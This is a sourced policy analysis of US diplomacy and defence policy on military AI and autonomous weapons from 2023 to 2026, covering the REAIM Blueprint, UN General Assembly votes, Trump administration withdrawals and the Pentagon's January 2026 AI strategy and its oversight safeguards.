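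The Blueprint has 20 points, compared with 25 in the Call to Action, but it is more specific. It identifies applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, and cyber operations (REAIM, 2024). It rules out transferring responsibility to machines and recommends legal reviews, testing and measures to build trust between states. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that the first summit had mainly created a shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, Reuters).

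Washington had reasons to like the text. The endorsing states agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and that governance should be flexible and realistic. They also listed the American Political Declaration and the CCW expert group among the initiatives that should complement each other.

But the Biden administration also accepted the word "control" in the non-binding Blueprint, though US delegates had resisted it in Geneva. The Blueprint calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". The concession was small, since the text does not define control or require any particular amount of it.

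The Blueprint also included the nuclear clause that the United States had removed from its Declaration ten months earlier. Its version calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in the same actions, and otherwise repeats the February 2023 text almost exactly. The Blueprint adds that this is without prejudice to "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This may have reassured governments that had feared legitimising nuclear weapons, although no negotiator is on record as saying so.

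China was one of roughly 30 countries whose governments attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. According to Just Security, China's main objection was to the nuclear language. Lee's report from the summit included no explanation from Beijing. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstated the dispute, because the Blueprint could not ban anything.

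Two months later, President Xi Jinping accepted a related principle when he and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This wording is narrower than the Blueprint's, which also covers actions that inform the decision. Those actions could include processing data from early-warning sensors. China may have objected to the wider scope, or it may have preferred to make the commitment directly to the United States, but the public record does not establish either explanation.

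### The October 2024 memorandum

The United States also added the nuclear principle to its domestic rules. On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, which directed national security agencies to adopt the technology faster and manage its risks. An accompanying framework divided the riskiest applications into prohibited uses and "high-impact" uses.

One prohibition barred agencies from using AI to "[r]emove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The administration thus used the phrase "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, although Directive 3000.09 avoids it.

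Most of the other prohibitions protected individual rights. Agencies could not, for instance, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained people were overseeing it. The framework did not prohibit autonomous weapons.

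Agencies could still use AI for high-impact purposes, but only with additional safeguards. A use was high-impact if the system's output would be a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, international norms or human rights. Examples were using biometric data alone to identify a person in real time for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency first had to assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight, although its chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements.

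The framework was stricter than the Political Declaration in that it named things agencies must not do. But like Directive 3000.09, it bound only the US government, and a later president could withdraw it.

### The first UN resolution on military AI

For most of 2024 the administration kept military AI out of its own work at the General Assembly. In March it sponsored a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. A senior official said the United States had excluded military uses to get consensus, and that governments had other places to discuss them.

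The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the First Committee that autumn. Their draft affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and encouraged states to address its risks and opportunities. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The United States supported the resolution, and Just Security later contrasted that support with the US vote in 2025.

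The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). On its page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) identifies it as the Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

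The United States could support the resolution while opposing a treaty, because the text did not open negotiations on one. Its support shows that at the end of 2024 Washington did not object in principle to the UN discussing military AI.

### The dispute over voluntary rules

Campaigners had suspected from the start that the Political Declaration was a way to avoid a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "an attempt to radically undermine" the global effort towards one. Human Rights Watch told the United States to define "appropriate" human judgment and to start negotiating binding law rather than "tinker" with political declarations. Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, called the American proposal a missed opportunity. She also thought the Call to Action was too weak because it would let governments develop whatever they liked as long as they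 could describe it as responsible.

The timing gave critics some grounds for suspicion, because support for a treaty was growing. A week after the summit in The Hague, 33 countries from the Americas met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In July 2023 the UN secretary-general urged states to conclude one by 2026. Depp, who was sympathetic to the US approach, described the Declaration as an American attempt to set the tone of the debate while others were calling for international regulation.

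Officials replied that the Declaration dealt with a different and larger problem. If an intelligence program mistook a hospital for a military base and a human then ordered the strike, the Declaration would apply but a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons would not. A State Department official denied that Washington wanted to bypass the Geneva talks, and said that disagreement there should not prevent progress elsewhere.

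This answers part of the criticism, because software that recommends targets can contribute to unlawful attacks. But the Declaration's wider scope is no reason to oppose a treaty on the narrower subject, because governments could adopt both. The Defense Department described the Declaration as a complement to the proposal the United States and its allies had made in Geneva. That proposal was also non-binding and mainly meant to clarify existing law.

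The administration therefore needed a separate argument against a treaty. In March 2023 a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate one, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, so talks would probably fail. The spokesperson said states that wanted a treaty should first support the allied proposal, even if they saw it only as an intermediate step.

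Asked in her April 2024 interview whether there was a place for a legally binding agreement, Stewart answered, "Eventually, yes," provided that governments could agree on the best approach. She worried that a treaty would soon be out of date and that AI had no standard definition. She thought governments could agree on practice first and law later, and her model was the campaign against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The United States had first promised not to conduct such tests, then won the support of 155 countries for a UN resolution, and by 2024 had persuaded 37 to make national commitments.

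Stewart's objections were stronger against a treaty on all military AI than against one on autonomous weapons, because the usual definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on a definition of AI. A treaty can also allow for new technology. Stewart herself mentioned that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members update the lists of chemicals it covers. But compliance would be harder to check than with limits on anti-satellite missiles. Other countries can see a missile destroy a satellite and create debris, but they cannot easily see whether software or a person chose a target.

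Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association had a more basic objection. He told Breaking Defense that the principles were commendable, but that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity". Kimball and Giacomo raised a similar problem with Stewart, asking about press reports that Israeli officers had approved targets from the Lavender system with little review. The Declaration's measure on training is meant to prevent this kind of automation bias. Stewart agreed that countries should take steps against it but would not comment on Lavender. Israel had not endorsed the Declaration, and even if it had, other members would have had no formal procedure for raising the case.

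It is harder to show that the Declaration prevented a treaty, because the consensus rule in Geneva had already blocked one for years. Endorsing the Declaration also did not stop governments from pursuing binding rules. Austria led the oversight working group while it campaigned for a treaty, and in late 2023 it introduced a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which Stewart said the United States had supported. The Declaration may have eased diplomatic pressure on Washington by giving its delegates something to offer, but pressure from treaty supporters continued.

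Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the Declaration could even become a practical path to a binding agreement, according to CNAS. For that to happen, governments would have had to turn its general principles into shared practices, and Washington would have had to accept that some of them should become law. The working groups had only begun to develop those practices when the process stopped in 2025.

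## 2025: the Trump administration turns against international rules on AI

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, according to the legal database CounselStack. Biden's order had dealt mostly with civilian AI, and its repeal left the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons in force. By the end of the year the United States had also refused to join a voluntary statement in Paris, the meetings under its own Political Declaration had stopped, and its diplomats had voted against UN resolutions much like ones they had supported in 2024.

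### The January orders

On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

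The order contains nothing about treaties, the UN or weapons, and it doesn't name Directive 3000.09 or Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. But its goal mattered for diplomacy, because a government that aims at dominance has less reason to accept limits in common with its rivals, even voluntary ones. Biden's officials had also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they spent two years persuading other governments to accept shared principles.

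On 4 February, Trump issued a third order, Order 14199, which required the secretary of state to review every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty to which it was a party. Eleven months later, as a result of the review, he ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations.

### The Political Declaration loses its meetings

The Political Declaration was an early casualty. Its meetings and working groups stopped with the change of administration, as Just Security reported.

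The Trump administration is not known to have said publicly whether the United States still adheres to the Declaration. A government can leave its name on a non-binding declaration and do nothing more, without formally withdrawing. The UN secretary-general's report of June 2025 still included the Declaration among current initiatives on military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. In the autumn, however, when US diplomats at the UN listed their country's achievements in responsible military AI, they left out the Declaration, although it was the most obvious example of American leadership abroad. The omission suggests that the new administration did not regard the Declaration as its own, but it was not a renunciation.

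The Declaration mostly restated Pentagon policy, so the halt removed no rule that applied to US forces. Countries with little experience of military AI lost more, because they had joined partly to learn from the Pentagon. Just Security suggested that the REAIM summits could take over the work of turning principles into practice, but the organisers had postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026.

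### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was part of the series of general AI summits that Britain began in 2023, and had no formal link to REAIM. About sixty countries, including China, endorsed a non-binding closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement mainly concerned civilian matters such as access to the technology, jobs and energy use. Some governments also adopted a separate declaration at the summit on human control over AI-enabled weapons.

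Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest public account of American thinking in his speech to the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said international rules should encourage the technology instead of strangling it. A year later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told another summit that Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

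In his speech, Vance argued against regulation in general and did not say which clauses of the statement the United States could not accept. The British government also rejected the statement, but for different reasons. It complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The refusal to endorse the Paris statement is good evidence that the administration distrusted international statements about AI safety and regulation. It is weaker evidence of the administration's views on military AI, since the statement contained little about it. But it showed that the administration could now find even a non-binding text unacceptable.

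### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, the White House released the plan that Trump had ordered. In the opening passage, the administration described a race for global dominance and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain military as well as economic benefits.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has one section on driving the adoption of AI in the Defense Department and another on high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The administration wanted the military to adopt AI aggressively while keeping it secure and reliable. The plan's proposals included a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, but no new limits on autonomous weapons. It also proposed agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

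The administration was still interested in whether AI works safely. The plan also calls for investment in interpretability (the study of how AI models reach their outputs), methods for controlling AI systems, and tests of the national security risks of the most advanced models. But these are mostly technical tasks for American agencies and researchers, and the plan does not make them a subject for international negotiation.

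In the AI Action Plan, the passage on international bodies is headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration supported cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many initiatives, at the UN and elsewhere, had produced burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. This was a change of tone, as the United States had itself proposed a non-binding code of conduct for autonomous weapons in 2021. The country would still take part in these bodies, where its diplomats were to argue vigorously for approaches that favour innovation, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

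On the same day, Trump issued an executive order to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, an approach the administration preferred to negotiated rules (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). The government would help companies export complete packages of AI technology. A country that bought one would come to depend on American technology, and probably on American technical standards too.

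So the administration still wanted other countries to share a set of standards, provided they were American. The Political Declaration had served a similar purpose by turning Pentagon policy into an international text. But other governments had negotiated the Declaration's wording and made Washington delete parts of it, while a customer has much less say over the standards built into a product.

### The September speech at the UN

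On 24 September 2025, South Korea chaired a Security Council debate on AI and international security. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the members to preserve human control over every use of force. He also repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said it "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Today's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the UN's transcript of the debate, he accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and create instability, but said American national security systems would meet the standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in US law. He did not mention international humanitarian law, on which the United States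 had based its case in Geneva for a decade. He dismissed "so-called existential risk", the idea that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, as one of several ideological fixations, and proposed spreading secure American technology through "dealmaking and diplomacy".

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said the tone differed from earlier US statements. The contrast was sharp because the United States had convened a Security Council meeting on AI in 2024. Kratsios's sentence was also broader than the debate required. The Council was not voting on a resolution that day, and the UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on governance, deal only with civilian uses. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* linked the speech to the July export order and to the administration's doubts that AI poses any large-scale risk that would justify global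 rules.

US diplomats applied the same position to military AI a month later, in the First Committee. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for delivery on 27 October, called efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. It said that AI would give commanders a better picture of the battlefield and so reduce unintentional harm, and that AI could increase confidence in arms control agreements, presumably by making violations easier to detect. It also said that the United States continued to set the "global gold standard" for the responsible military use of AI.

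### Three votes against

The First Committee voted on three resolutions about military AI on 6 November 2025, and the full General Assembly adopted all three on 1 December. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the totals for both stages. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against them in the Assembly. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

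| Resolution | First Committee, 6 November | General Assembly, 1 December | Votes against in the Assembly | US vote on the 2024 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, AI in the military domain | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | In favour |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | In favour |
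| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | No earlier resolution |

Sources differ on one committee figure, the number of votes in favour of the first resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives 166, while Reaching Critical Will gives 163.

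In 2024 only North Korea and Russia opposed the first resolution on AI in the military domain. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution, which the Netherlands and South Korea again sponsored. Another 66 states joined them as sponsors, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, so the United States was opposing many of its closest allies. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

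The United States and Russia voted the same way, but their reasons seem to have been almost opposite. In the September debate, Russia's delegate supported a coordinating role for the UN on AI. He attacked summits on the responsible military use of AI as gatherings that excluded most developing countries. He wanted the CCW expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission to handle military questions. The United States objected to the UN's role and was willing to talk elsewhere.

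The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and Israel had abstained, but both voted against the new one. Bruun and colleagues thought the likely causes were the change of US administration, growing geopolitical tension and national objections to the wording.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) is modest, and in one respect it asked less of governments than the 2024 resolution, which had set up two days of consultations in New York. The new resolution only encouraged further exchanges. Its preamble even included a favourite American argument, that new technology could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) expressed extreme disappointment that the resolution did not launch treaty negotiations.

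The most contested paragraph urged the CCW's parties to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Five states voted against it in the Assembly and 14 abstained. The United States had long opposed negotiations on a binding treaty, so any administration had a reason to dislike this paragraph, but the Biden administration had supported the previous resolution despite that opposition.

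**AI in nuclear command.** Mexico introduced the third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming this. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to Just Security.

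This vote is weaker evidence of Trump's policy than the other two, because France and the United Kingdom also voted against and there was no earlier resolution to compare the US position with. The vote also does not show that Washington wanted to let machines make nuclear decisions. The preamble notes the US-Chinese affirmation of November 2024 on human control, and a similar commitment by France and the United Kingdom that covers all critical actions.

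The demand in resolution 80/23 was broader than either commitment because it covered command and communications systems as a whole. These include warning sensors and data links, which a nuclear power might want to automate. The three Western nuclear powers may also have objected to the Assembly making any demands about their arsenals.

### The American explanation

After the committee vote on military AI, the US delegation explained its opposition in three short paragraphs. Its *Explanation of vote* objects to UN control, makes a claim about American leadership and offers to talk elsewhere.

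The US delegation objected that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with central control over AI and over American "warfighters". It described any attempt to settle AI's future through the UN as a "gross violation of national sovereignty" that would also hold back innovation.

Taken literally, this has little to do with the text of resolution 80/58, whose main new element is a decision to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Governments were to share their views on the secretary-general's report, including the opportunities and challenges of military AI, proposals for rules and possible next steps. International organisations, companies, academics and civil society could take part. UNODA would support the meeting and send the First Committee a factual summary. The Assembly also encouraged states to work on the subject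 nationally, regionally and globally.

None of this gave the UN any authority over a country's armed forces. The meeting had no mandate to negotiate, and no state had to attend. Klare (2026) reported that the United States stayed away from the exchanges in June 2026.

The American argument is stronger as a prediction. The delegation said the resolution risked *starting* down a path, and some evidence supports this. Guterres had recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and in September he told the Security Council that states should clearly regulate military uses. Bruun and colleagues thought the exchanges could be a step towards such a process. Just Security thought they might lead to an open-ended working group, a formal UN body open to every member state.

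The talks on autonomous weapons had also begun modestly, with informal meetings in 2014. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate an instrument based on those talks. An official had some reason to fear that talks on all military AI would follow a similar course in a forum where the United States could not block a majority.

Still, the prediction does not justify the language about control and sovereignty. More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons had created no new legal duties for the United States. Even if the exchanges led to a treaty, Washington could refuse to ratify it. To reassure governments that were moving slowly, the sponsors had also proposed a gradual approach when they presented the text, and said that they did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript.

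The United States could not stop the exchanges by voting against them, and a government worried about where a discussion is heading usually has more influence if it takes part. A majority of states can shape expectations about military AI without American consent, and those expectations may affect US allies who fight alongside American forces. Only three states in the Assembly voted against the paragraph that convened the exchanges, while five voted against the resolution as a whole. The published totals don't identify the three.

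The delegation's second reason was that the United States "has been and will continue to be the 'gold standard'" for the use of AI. As evidence, it said the Pentagon had issued rules for autonomous weapons and adopted ethical principles for military AI before any other armed forces did. The claim about autonomous weapons fits the history of Directive 3000.09.

But being first does not prove that American rules are still the best, and so little is public about the Pentagon's weapon reviews that outsiders cannot check how well it applies those rules. The claim is also a poor reason to avoid talks, because if American practice is the best in the world, a meeting where governments compare practices is a good place to promote it.

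At the end of its statement, the delegation thanked the sponsors and said that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Read literally, this leaves room for REAIM, for talks between two governments and for the Political Declaration itself. It is unclear how much the offer meant. The administration had already let the main American forum outside the UN go quiet, and the October statement had criticised attempts to control AI through "other global bodies" as well as the UN. The two statements are consistent if Washington was willing to discuss military AI anywhere except in a body that might try to regulate it. The REAIM summit three months later was an opportunity to show this.

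In the same explanation that autumn, the US delegation joined the consensus on a UN resolution about the security of information and communications technology. It said it remained "deeply disappointed" by references to gender and the UN's development goals in the report behind that resolution, and it rejected several paragraphs. The administration could therefore object to parts of a UN text and still accept the whole, but it voted against the resolution on military AI.

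Klare connected that choice to Trump's talk of a race for AI dominance and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would threaten their work on advanced models. The link to the race is well supported, because US officials referred to the Action Plan at the UN. The influence of the companies is Klare's inference. The explanation refers to innovation but not to the industry's wishes.

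### Leaving 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026, acting on a review he had ordered the previous February, Trump directed all departments and agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN system and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. For the UN entities, withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part in them or funding them, as far as the law permits.

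The reasons resembled those in the explanation of vote. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that many of the organisations promoted "global governance" and other programmes that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength. It also complained that taxpayers had spent billions of dollars on these bodies for little return.

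Most of the organisations, such as the UN's climate convention, its population fund and an advisory committee on cotton, have nothing to do with weapons. A few are closer to military affairs. Trump ordered withdrawal from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons, and from the International Law Commission, which helps to develop and codify international law. The list also includes the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

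Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) describes the symbolic effect as obvious but the practical effect as harder to measure, partly because the administration had already disengaged from some of these bodies. For military AI, the immediate effect was small. The United States remained in the UN and could still vote in the General Assembly and its First Committee. The list did not include REAIM, which is a series of summits with no membership to give up. The memorandum did not affect the CCW either, so the United States kept its seat in the expert group in Geneva and its power to block a consensus there. Trump's review of other organisations and treaties continued, so more withdrawals could follow.

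## January 2026: a military AI strategy built on speed

On 9 January 2026, two days after President Trump ordered the withdrawals from international organisations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a six-page memo on military AI, titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The department issued two related memos the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

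Hegseth's aim is an "AI-first" force. He wants every part of the department to ask how it would have designed its procedures and tactics if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild them that way rather than just add AI to existing work. He based this on Trump's policy, set a year earlier, of sustaining American dominance in AI.

### Seven projects and a board to remove barriers

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the change.

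| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Bring elite units and technology developers together to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Improve and speed up AI-based simulation |
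| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" on adversaries |
| Administration | GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models, at all classification levels |
| Administration | Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

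Each project has one accountable leader, who must demonstrate progress every month. Each project's intended users were to carry out a first demonstration within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to speed up in the same way.

Swarm Forge and Agent Network matter most for the international debate. Swarm Forge is a competition for new tactics, and some of its experiments could involve autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not restrict such experiments.

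Agent Network extends to what Hegseth calls "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. If a human still approves each strike, the directive mostly doesn't apply to the software. Hegseth set no minimum time for that person to spend on a target and didn't specify what they must check.

Hegseth also made future funding for AI tools depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a budget review. In the unclassified memo, he did not order any comparable measure of errors or harm to civilians.

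To speed up approvals, Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that do not come from an act of Congress. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, and it is unclear whether he meant the board to have this power.

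Michael supervises the Pentagon's AI office and is responsible for the board. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, though either of the other two can still refuse.

The push for autonomy has continued. In autumn 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for organising it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

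### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. On that reading, Hegseth accepted that the armed forces will sometimes use systems that do not behave as intended.

This matters more for some systems than others. If an AI agent mishandles a travel claim, someone can correct it later, but if it proposes the wrong building as a target, people may die before anyone notices. Hegseth did not distinguish between such cases or give evidence that delay is the greater risk in both.

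In a passage on a "wartime approach to blockers", Hegseth told the department to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regarded testing requirements themselves as possible obstacles, though he may have wanted only to remove whatever slows testing down.

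He does propose another way to find faults, by having operators try AI tools in the field and give feedback within days. Developers are then to send out updates quickly. This works well for common faults but poorly for rare and serious ones, because the first sign of those may be an accident.

The target for commercial models makes testing harder still. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He is right that AI models improve quickly and that a force relying on year-old ones gives up much of the benefit. But a new model may fail at tasks that its predecessor handled well, so testers would have to repeat much of their work within those 30 days.

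They may also know little about how the model works. The Air Force complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the GAO's findings, describes the complaint.

Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially. Changing models every month would also be hard to reconcile with that rule, unless the changes were minor or officials waived the review.

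### What "responsible AI" now means

Since 2021 the Pentagon has used the term "responsible AI" for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Hegseth set out to clarify the term under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

He rejected "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion and social ideology" and barred the department from using models whose ideological "tuning" keeps them from answering truthfully. He gave the AI office 90 days to make objectivity a main criterion for buying models.

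Hegseth also rejected models that come with "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their models for certain purposes. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, a company could not enforce a ban against the Pentagon on using its model in weapons that fire without human approval if that use was legal. The United States maintains that international humanitarian law does not require human control as such, so its lawyers could well consider the use legal. Hegseth did not explain who would settle legal disagreements, a question that became important in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

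The clause removes only the supplier's limits. Congress, the president and the Pentagon can still prohibit uses that international law allows, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to a weapon whatever the contract permits. But the Pentagon can change or waive its own directive, while it would have needed the supplier's agreement to lift a ban the supplier had imposed.

Hegseth also told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, but he set no deadline and did not list the documents affected. He neither repealed nor mentioned the ethical principles of 2020. GAO's auditors later described the memo as clarifying that responsible AI means using models without such usage limits. That definition does not cover whether a system is reliable or whether people can switch it off, both central to the 2020 principles.

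### Which safeguards remain

Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) said the directive was last updated in January 2023, and that summer the Arms Control Association described the directive's review process as existing policy.

In June, Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so a new version was due by September. The Pentagon is not known to have published one by early December.

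The 2020 principles also remain in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, still treats them as the basis of responsible AI at the Pentagon. According to a Department of War summary, Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the 2022 responsible AI strategy. If the AI office rewrites that strategy to match Hegseth's memo, it could therefore change the rules for weapons without amending the directive.

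The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the directive's review process into law, so that a board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive it. Its draft defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would also create a database of failures and near misses. The text came largely from Democrats, but the Republican majority accepted it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the committee evidently thought that fast adoption and a mandatory review were compatible.

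The offices that test weapons and oversee AI have lost much of their capacity, although most of the cuts came before the strategy.

**Weapons testing.** In May 2025 Hegseth reorganised the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing of major weapons and reports to him and to Congress. He said the office did redundant work that no law required, and that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The reorganisation cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

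It has since regained some posts, and the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 in January 2026. But it oversaw only 173 programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 in 2024, partly because some programmes ended or merged. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

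Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cited GAO's findings in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They pointed out that the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts in a fast-track route for developing weapons. This is a particular concern for AI because a department trying to move quickly will probably use that route for more projects.

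The public can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 its unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that members of Congress wanted an explanation. The Senate's draft bill would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

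In February 2026, only three of the Pentagon AI office's ten authorised responsible AI posts were filled (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring, Bot Mutiny reported. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

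The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The gap began before Trump returned to office, so his policies cannot be the only cause. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office down a level, so it reports to Michael instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared this would reduce attention to AI and create bureaucratic barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said the move had instead helped the office work "much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

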